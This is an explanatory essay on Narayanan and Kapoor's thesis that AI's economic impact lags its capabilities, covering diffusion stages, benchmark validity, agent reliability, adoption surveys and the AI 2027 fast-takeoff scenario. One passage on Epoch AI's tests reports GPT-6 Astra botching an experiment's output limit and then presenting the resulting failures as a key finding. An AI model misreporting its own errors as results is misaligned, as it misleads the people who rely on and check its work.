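# AI as Normal Technology: why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impact to lag its capabilities

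## What the distinction says and where it comes from

"AI as normal technology" is a thesis about how artificial intelligence changes economies and societies, and how fast. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate in the same field there, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. They argue that a new AI model changes little by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to adopt the product and learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step has its own bottlenecks, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, even if the models keep improving quickly. Ezra Klein, introducing Narayanan on the podcast episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), called the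 essay "extremely influential". Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding it into a book.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against judging AI's social impact by the pace of model releases, whether that pace seems fast or slow. Interest in their essay jumped in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that these new converts may have misunderstood the thesis. They explained that it predicts slow impact whether or not capabilities stall, so neither a weak release nor a sudden breakthrough would be evidence for or against it.

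### Four stages, sometimes counted as three

Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* to mean the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is building products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is a person, team or firm deciding to use such a product and spending time learning how. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, along with the changes needed to make that use productive. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the blog Second Thoughts that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, lists these as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms.

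A fifth term, *deployment*, causes a lot of confusion. A company deploys a capability when it makes it available, which it can now do for hundreds of millions of people almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as only one step in diffusion. They want to know how many people use the capability, for how long, and for what.

The number of stages varies across Narayanan and Kapoor's texts, but the argument is the same. The essay's summary lists three (methods, applications and adoption), while its first figure, Narayanan's later slides and the guide use four. Economists have long divided technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into an early part, in which individuals change their habits, and a later part, which Narayanan calls "adaptation", in which structures change. The summary's "adoption" covers both.

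The four-stage version is better because it separates individual choices from collective ones. A person can decide alone to try a chatbot, but rewriting a licensing law or redrawing the division of labour in a hospital requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor think user behaviour changes slowly but predictably, while collective problems can go unsolved for a very long time. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The three-stage version makes this difference easy to miss. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the pair's work for the legal journal Jotwell (2026), illustrates the three stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the work of convincing law firms to adopt the tool en masse. His example stops before firms work out what to do differently now that they have the tool, which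 is where the slowest part of the four-stage version would begin.

### One example through the chain

In World Bank conference slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan uses software as his running example. He starts from the large language model. Hardly anyone writes software with a bare model. Programmers instead use an application, the AI code editor, in which the model drafts and corrects code alongside them. In early adoption, individuals create simple apps for themselves. He labels the last stage "extreme personalization".

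He explained that label in July 2026, in a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning that he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If coding agents could one day write programs of ten million lines without filling them with bugs and security holes, it would make little sense for billions of people to share one program. Each team could have custom software, the work might move in-house, and the purpose of software companies would be in question. Narayanan presents all of this as speculation, but he is more confident that adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents early. The changes so far belong to the stage before adaptation. Programmers first tried "vibe coding", which roughly means describing what you want and accepting what comes back, found that it was a poor way to build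 production software, and moved on to more disciplined ways of directing agents.

Narayanan also gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, suit methods. Uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a product, suit applications. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators such as productivity track adaptation. Many bad arguments about AI use one stage's measure to draw conclusions about a later stage. A model can top every coding benchmark without helping programmers finish sooner. Even if it does help, few programmers may use it, and even if nearly all of them say in a survey that they do, the industry may produce about as much as it did before.

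| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (invention) | Large language model | Benchmarks | Herding: researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Applications (innovation) | AI code editor | Uplift studies | Being able to do a task is not doing it reliably |
| Adoption ("early adoption" in the slides) | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
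| Diffusion ("adaptation" in the slides) | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speed limit" to mean a bottleneck that caps how fast a stage can go. Narayanan's list of speed limits includes diffusion itself. He reasons that AI has already learned what it could from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires users. Slow uptake therefore holds back the products, so later stages affect earlier ones too. This makes the thesis much stronger than a claim about delay. If society lagged the laboratories by a fixed number of years, fast progress in the laboratories would still reach everyone on schedule. With a feedback loop, slow adoption also slows progress in the laboratories. *Lab vs. Life* notes the likely reply that some skills, above all coding, can be developed in the lab with much less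 help from users.

### Where the idea comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they adapted their framework from "classic diffusion-of-innovations theory". Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist at Ohio State University, popularised that theory in a 1962 book that drew together more than 500 earlier studies. Much of the early work was about farming, and the best-known case is Ryan and Gross's 1943 study of hybrid seed corn in Iowa. Farmers took more than ten years to adopt the seed, and in the first years after adopting it, most planted it on only a fraction of their land. A survey could therefore count a farmer as an adopter even if he planted hybrid seed on very little of his land, and people now have a very similar dispute over AI usage figures.

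Rogers largely took the innovation as given and asked how it spreads through a population. Narayanan and Kapoor add earlier stages for the laboratory and the product, and pay more attention to the reorganisation at the end. Their favourite precedent for that reorganisation is the decades that factories took to rebuild themselves around electric power. The early stages resemble an older "linear model" of innovation that scholars have largely dropped, because real technologies do not move neatly from one stage to the next. The feedback loop partly answers that criticism, although the four-column table still makes the process look linear.

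The essay also draws on Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University's Elliott School, citing his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) under its first figure. Ding used historical cases and statistics to study why some states gained more than others from past industrial revolutions. He emphasizes the institutions that spread a technology through the whole economy, whereas historians of great-power competition tend to ask who got the breakthrough first. Similarly, Narayanan rejects the idea that the first country to reach some AI capability milestone will collect the economic rewards, because he thinks no single milestone is enough to produce them.

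Borrowing from the history of earlier technologies has an obvious weakness. Seed corn never helped farmers work out how to plant it, and electric motors did not redesign factories, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do the equivalent. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced people to restructure them. History cannot rule this out, because no earlier general-purpose technology could adapt itself in this way.

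### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They predict that transformative economic and social effects will occur "on the timescale of decades". They describe this as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

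A "normal" technology can still have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. They also don't assume that capabilities will stall. The second part of their essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they decline to predict what follows it. Some readers think "normal" no longer means anything when it covers this much. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI systems, and asks how such a technology could be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. They write that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they wanted a title that signalled opposition to treating AI as an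 exception.

The best-known statement of the view Narayanan and Kapoor oppose is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published two weeks before their essay. In it, a company develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, largely inside its own laboratory. It does so through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The result is a fast takeoff, a passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in months or a few years. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days.) *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates takeoff, or how quickly capabilities improve, from diffusion, or how quickly those capabilities transform the economy once they exist. Capabilities could improve quickly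 inside laboratories while the economy outside barely changed. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on both being fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fast takeoff and expect diffusion to be slow even if one occurred, though the two groups have worked on a joint statement.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not make fully clear how far their thesis depends on AI not improving itself. In the guide, they extend it to a world with self-improving AI, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system and better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, but also that self-improvement would not suddenly put everyone out of work.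 He seems to expect the framework to survive self-improvement, while seeing this as where he is most likely to be wrong.

### Whether anything could refute it

Narayanan and Kapoor remark that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they are happy with that. Its core, they write, is the view that a long causal chain lies between capability and impact, with many points where people can intervene, and anyone who shares this view already accepts the thesis. They think it needs stating because people with the superintelligence worldview find a contradictory set of claims just as self-evident.

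One objection is that it is hard to see what would count against the thesis if normal technologies can be adopted quickly or slowly and do large or small harms. Ohm likes the label partly because it "can contain multitudes", but breadth that suits a slogan makes a hypothesis hard to test. The prescriptive part adds to the problem, because if companies recklessly handed control to AI systems and change came fast, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that society had ignored their advice.

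Some writers doubt that the dispute is empirical. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat prominent debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements over the history of technological change, more than as disagreements over the technologies. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces everything to whether AI can come to do all that humans do, only better. On this view, it is nearly a tautology that no jobs remain if AI can do this, and that some remain if it cannot. But this skips Narayanan and Kapoor's question, which is how long the world takes to change after the capability exists. Even if an AI system could do any job, it might still take years for people to permit its use, integrate it and trust it. Ohm places the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be unlike every earlier technology, while theahura thinks it has already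 shifted to the sceptics, but neither assignment is evidence about how fast anything will happen.

The objection holds for the causal picture taken alone, which rules out very little, but the timescale of "decades" rules out a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made some narrower predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. When the *AI 2027* authors asked them what the world will look like in 2027, they answered that it will look pretty much as it did in 2025. They refused to describe 2035 or 2045, on the ground that such scenario-writing only makes sense within the other side's worldview, and this refusal gives critics the most reason to be annoyed with them. Even so, the four stages provide a test that the word "normal" does not. If a new method appeared and, within a year or two, uplift studies, surveys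 of use and national productivity figures all jumped along with the benchmarks, the claim that each stage has its own speed limit would be false, or the limits would be too loose to matter.

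## Why a capable model is not yet a useful product

AI models' benchmark scores can rise sharply while studies of how much the models help people find little improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor give two main reasons. A benchmark often tests something other than the job people want done, and a model that can do a job once may not do it reliably. Anyone turning a model into a product has to deal with both problems.

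### What an exam score measures

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored in the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise. This became Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example of weak *construct validity*, meaning that a test does not measure what people take it to measure. In a passage quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that the exam heavily emphasises knowledge of the law over the practical skills that are hard to examine. Narayanan also points out in his World Bank slides that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. This emphasis on knowledge matters little for human candidates, because someone who has learned that much law has usually learned other skills too. A language model is unusually good at recall, so its score is much weaker evidence that it has those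 other skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from this. They think that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles professional work, and they make the same point about how little coding puzzles resemble real software engineering. This was a fair complaint about the tests of 2023, but newer tests are much closer to the job. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, which agents carry out with real office software. The top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores about 75%. But on the benchmark in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers law, finance and nine other fields, the best model scores 12%. Presumably most of the difference comes from how hard the designers made the tasks. A law firm can't tell from either score how much of its work it could hand over.

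### Fifty steps in a row

The second problem is the *capability-reliability gap*, the difference between being able to do a task and doing it correctly nearly every time. The gap matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take many actions in a row to reach a goal. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability r, the errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability rⁿ. Over 50 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable per step succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds about 95% of the time. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between these two agents in a short demonstration.

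Error correction greatly improves the success rate. If the agent, or some tool around it, catches and repairs half of the errors, the damaging error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step and the 50-step task succeeds about 78% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, success rises to 95%, as it would if the model itself made a tenth as many errors. A lot of product work consists of building such checks. Software development already has many of them, since compilers and test suites flag mistakes and programmers can go back to an earlier version, but an email to a client can't be taken back.

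Agents can also be bad at catching their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes experiments in which models made more mistakes when the record of their work contained earlier ones. Telling a model to check itself did not fully fix this, and taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but that works only when the task does not depend on earlier turns.

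Measured success does not follow the simple formula closely. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models on tasks of increasing length, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on long ones, where the formula predicts about 34%. One model, Qwen3 30B, fell short of the formula, with 22% on long tasks against a predicted 33%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes such shortfalls to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the formula already treats every error as fatal. Longer tasks probably have harder steps too, which would fit the paper's finding that DeepSeek V3 failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones. The formula helps explain why reliability matters, but it predicts the performance of any given agent poorly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) adds that the number of actions agents can handle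 depends on the domain. Agents that control a body can collapse after a handful of actions, while web agents cope well with the same number.

Kapoor and Narayanan have tried to measure reliability separately from capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve metrics. These cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, handles small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious damage when it does. An agent with 70% accuracy could always succeed on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case a company can use it for the tasks it handles. It could also fail at random 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless for unattended work. Their consistency metric averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each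 task, so the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.16. Narayanan reported in *What will be left for us to work on?* that accuracy rose sharply over about 24 months of model releases, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

This is the best direct evidence for the gap, but an agent that failed every task every time would also score a perfect 1 for consistency. When a model goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, it becomes more capable, but its consistency score falls. This may explain some of the flat trend.

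Results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, look much better for the technology. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model's chance of success drops to a given threshold. For GPT-4 in 2023, that length was four minutes at a 50% threshold and 37 seconds at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was fourteen and a half hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%. The gap between the two lengths is huge, and wider than it was for GPT-4, but the length at 80% grew about a hundredfold in three years. The two sets of results are consistent if agents become reliable on short tasks while remaining erratic near the limit of their abilities, and that limit keeps rising. In that case, the capability-reliability gap is a delay before reliability catches up, and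 it has already closed for many short tasks. An 80% success rate is still far too low for any task where failure has serious consequences.

### Learning on the road

Some of the remaining unreliability shows up only when people use the product. Developers use data from these failures to build a version that people can trust with a little more, which then fails in new places. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this feedback loop between use and development with two systems that learned by practising.

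According to *Lab vs. Life*, DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training against itself. It could play millions of games because losing did no harm and the rules determined who won. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because each round had to happen on roads with other people on them, so developers could only expand a little at a time. *Lab vs. Life* also describes a night when Waymo's cars crowded into their parking lot and honked at one another incessantly, a fault that developers would be unlikely to think of simulating.

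Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Driverless taxis are a success, but the public couldn't hail one until long after capable prototypes existed.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe other knowledge that a model cannot get from the internet. Much of what makes an organisation work is tacit knowledge, which employees have but nobody has written down. Some of the rest is secret or private. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will not, and in their view should not, let AI developers scale those up quickly.

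Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an opposing trend, which they call the *ladder of generality*. Each rung is a more general method that needs less work per application. Programmers once wrote explicit rules for each task, machine learning let them supply examples instead, and a large language model often needs only an instruction. Building a translation app has become almost trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against extending this trend to an AI that does everything without anyone having to build applications. They say the effort has not fallen in this way for consequential tasks that are hard to simulate and where errors do serious harm.

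The cost of fitting a general system to a particular job can also keep a product from being built. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A computer vision system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across the economy, firms could profitably automate only 23% of vision work, measured by what they pay workers to do it. The estimate rises to as much as 88% if vendors sell one system to a whole industry. These figures describe an older kind of AI, and a chatbot subscription looks much closer to the 88% case because the same system is sold to many customers.

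### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tested how well general models perform without much product work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round of tests in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from the staff's own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

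The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Before such work is useful, someone who could have run the experiment has to find mistakes like that.

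In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had just reported a record score of 174 on that index for Fable 5.2, up from the 166 that Mantell and Stewart reported for Fable 5.1 in October. This is another example of the construct validity problem, because even the model with the record benchmark score did not meet the standard for the job.

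The test is limited evidence because it covered only a dozen or so tasks at one small research group, and the graders were judging attempts at their own jobs. Still, it shows how a product can become useful quite suddenly. A model at 90% of the required standard may save little time, and the next one may take over the task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

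Agents have advanced furthest in software. As of late 2026, they often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, notes that METR's chart covers software engineering tasks, though people tend to read it as a forecast for office work in general.

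### Would a faster learner need the road?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the self-driving example proves very little. Teenagers learn to drive within months of irregular practice, some in twenty hours or less. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group attributes the slow loop to poor *data efficiency*, which means that current AI needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing. It sees no reason for this inefficiency to last, or for AI to stop at the human level. It also thinks general models need little product work, because people can consult one as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

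The slow loop hardly applies to tasks that are easy to check. A computer can grade millions of attempts at a proof or a program, so even a learner that needs many attempts improves quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in mathematics and programming, apparently since the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that tasks which are harder to verify may not have shared in it. For programming, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore has to rest on the other parts of the job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineers' work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and being accountable for the result. If coding and debugging took no time and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would work 1.5 times as fast. The gain is limited to that only if AI doesn't speed up the other two thirds.

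Safe driving takes a lot of testing to verify, and a teenage learner is a weaker comparison for AI than it seems. A sixteen-year-old brings sixteen years of seeing and moving to the first lesson, though pretraining may come to do the same for AI. More importantly, learning to drive differs from proving that one drives safely. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in N trials, testers need about 3N trials without a failure. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so showing that a car does better takes well over 200 million miles without a death, however quickly the software learned. Society lets teenagers drive without this proof because it knows roughly how dangerous they are and accepts the risk. It could decide the same about AI, and testers can learn a good deal from minor crashes and simulations, but learning from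 less data does not remove the need for evidence of safety.

A general model needs very little product work when a competent person reads each answer and can ignore a bad one. Narayanan's rule of thumb is that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being used where the stakes are high. The AI in the paralegal comparison isn't automated, since the lawyer is still there to check its work.

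The AI Futures Project's objection is strongest on tacit knowledge. New employees learn how a workplace operates by watching and asking questions for a few weeks, and a sufficiently efficient learner could do the same. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one, but that failure doesn't look permanent. The objection is weaker for experiments on people. A better learner might need fewer patients in a drug trial, or learn more from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT each day, but it would still have to wait five years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period.

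## How fast people and organisations take AI up

Even a reliable product changes very little until people use it. The two sides also disagree about how fast people are taking AI up, partly because they mix up four quantities. *Access* is how many people could use a capability. The *share of people using it* includes anyone who answers yes in a survey, even someone who has opened a chatbot twice. *Intensity of use* is how much of their time people spend using it. The *measured effect* is what changes as a result, such as hours saved or output per worker. People now get access to new capabilities almost at once, but the other three quantities lag far behind.

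### From users to hours

Narayanan and Kapoor address a widely reported finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of these people used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran the survey behind this finding and have repeated it every quarter since. They publish the results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* and through FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

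| Americans aged 18–64 | First figure | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults using generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% (August 2024) | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers using it for their job | 33.3% (August 2024) | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of work hours spent using it | 4.1% (around the end of 2024) | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.4% (late 2024) | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The earlier figures for adults come from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, who now put August 2024 nearly five points above the number the essay quoted. Those for hours of use come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

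Dividing the August figures by the 40.5% of workers who use AI gives the average for a user. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spend 13% of their working time with AI (5.3 ÷ 40.5), or a little over five hours of a 40-hour week. They save 5% (2.1 ÷ 40.5), or about two hours, so each hour with AI saves roughly 24 minutes. Use varies a lot around this average. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day.

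The time savings are workers' own guesses, and the survey probably understates how much time the heaviest users save. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people how many more hours last week's work would have taken without AI, and the highest answer they can choose is "more than 4". A programmer whose agents did thirty hours of work overnight has to give the same answer as a colleague who saved five. Hours of use also understate AI's contribution, because they leave out the work agents do while the programmer sleeps. Both measures will become less accurate as more people use agents.

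If employers got the whole benefit, saving 2.1% of hours would make output per hour about 2% higher than it would be without AI, but they may be getting much less. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed Korean workers and found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%, but that the time saved had almost no correlation with changes in workers' output. Workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job, which is good for them but won't show up in productivity statistics.

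### The fall in August 2026

Between May and August 2026, the share of workers using AI for their jobs fell by 4.7 percentage points, back to about where it had been in late 2025. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, had 13,920 employed respondents over the four waves up to May, or about 3,480 per wave. If the August wave was about as large, the standard error of the change is

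√(0.452 × 0.548 / 3,480 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 3,480) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points. The fall is about four times that. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the true error larger, but the error would have to double before chance became a plausible explanation.

The formula assumes a random sample, but the respondents come from a paid online panel. A change in who answered seems more likely to me than a drop in AI use.

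The share of adults using AI for any purpose barely moved. Kemp reported for the polling company Gallup, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, that 30% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the figure for August at 32%. The fall is also odd because hours of use dropped by a sixth, proportionally more than the number of users, while hours saved hardly changed. If occasional users had given up, hours of use should have fallen proportionally less than the number of users.

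Earlier drops have been false alarms. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, work use dipped from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024 and then rose six times in a row. Futurism's *Working Hands* reported that a Stanford economist's survey showed a drop from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025, but Bick and colleagues recorded an increase at around the same time. Still, the latest fall cut annual growth in work use from ten percentage points in the year to May 2026 to only three in the year to August.

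### Faster than the personal computer

The same survey provides the strongest figure for the view that AI is spreading unusually fast. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a little over three years, while personal computers took roughly ten, though the August figure for AI is back below 44%. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with household technologies, which have been spreading faster over time. A technology took around 40 years to reach 70% of American households in 1900 and around 17 years in 2000. ChatGPT spread faster than even that trend, with 30% of Americans using it weekly after about two and a half years.

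Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with computers ignores how many hours people used each technology and how much a computer cost. The point about hours is fair. Cost helps explain why AI spread faster, but doesn't change the fact that it did. An employer in 1985 had to buy a computer for every desk, whereas a chatbot runs on the computers an office already has.

Their broader reply is that "deployment is not diffusion". They single out a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social networks are of little use until other people join, and that Netflix required a subscription. More importantly, two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work. They also argued that growth slowed sharply once ChatGPT ran out of curious early users, since its user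 count apparently only doubled over the following year. Later figures undermine this argument. Epoch AI cites reports that ChatGPT went from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment "probably made diffusion slightly faster". "Slightly" looks too weak for the share of people using AI, but the evidence supports them much better on whether the later parts of diffusion have sped up.

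### Learning curves

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 arrived with an automatic switch that chose the model for the user, and use of thinking models rose sharply. The 1% figure shows that access is a poor guide to use, but OpenAI got past much of this bottleneck by changing the product, without users having to learn anything.

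Bick and colleagues asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which they used AI for. They describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same researchers, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them, and that share is never above 70% for any task. AI use also varies widely among people doing nearly the same work, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference.

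Experience seems to explain more. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Keen people probably start earlier and use it more anyway, so this alone doesn't prove that experience increases use. However, workers whose jobs happen to suit AI are also more likely to use it outside work, which fits the idea that people learn to use it at work and apply the skill elsewhere. If so, people should keep finding more uses for AI even if the models stop improving. This learning seems to take months or years rather than decades.

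### Doctors, lawyers and the sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is the main limit on how fast organisations adopt AI for high-stakes work. In earlier research they compiled about 50 uses of *predictive optimization*, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. Examples include predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistics, usually regression on a handful of chosen variables. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that use in these fields lags invention by decades, largely because complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used.

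Narayanan and Kapoor's cautionary example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, developed the tool, which did well in internal tests. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. These results give hospitals a good reason to be cautious, but they are weaker evidence that hospitals are cautious, because hundreds had already installed the tool.

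The AI Futures Project thinks these examples belong to the 2010s. A hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions and train its staff before anyone could use a sepsis predictor, whereas a doctor can simply open a chatbot. The group therefore expects the most aggressive users to set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. (It cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which is a separate argument.)

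Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such totals mix serious uses with mundane ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is so far from 76% that the two surveys almost certainly measured different things. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that asking for a second opinion is sensible, since even an unreliable system can help a doctor catch errors.

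The 2026 data partly support both sides. Adoption is high where people have freedom in how they work, including among chief executives (around 80%) and special education teachers (71%). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, also find that workers use AI informally in some firms that have not adopted it. But only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61% predicted from the work they do, and doctors use it less than predicted for prescribing treatments. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors are the likely reasons. Professionals who bypass the purchasing department to use AI are still liable for their patients.

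### Rebuilding the factory

The slowest part of diffusion is reorganisation, and the standard precedent is the electric motor. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and did not supply half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to every machine. Owners who replaced the engine with one electric motor kept the shaft and belts, and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them build on a single storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

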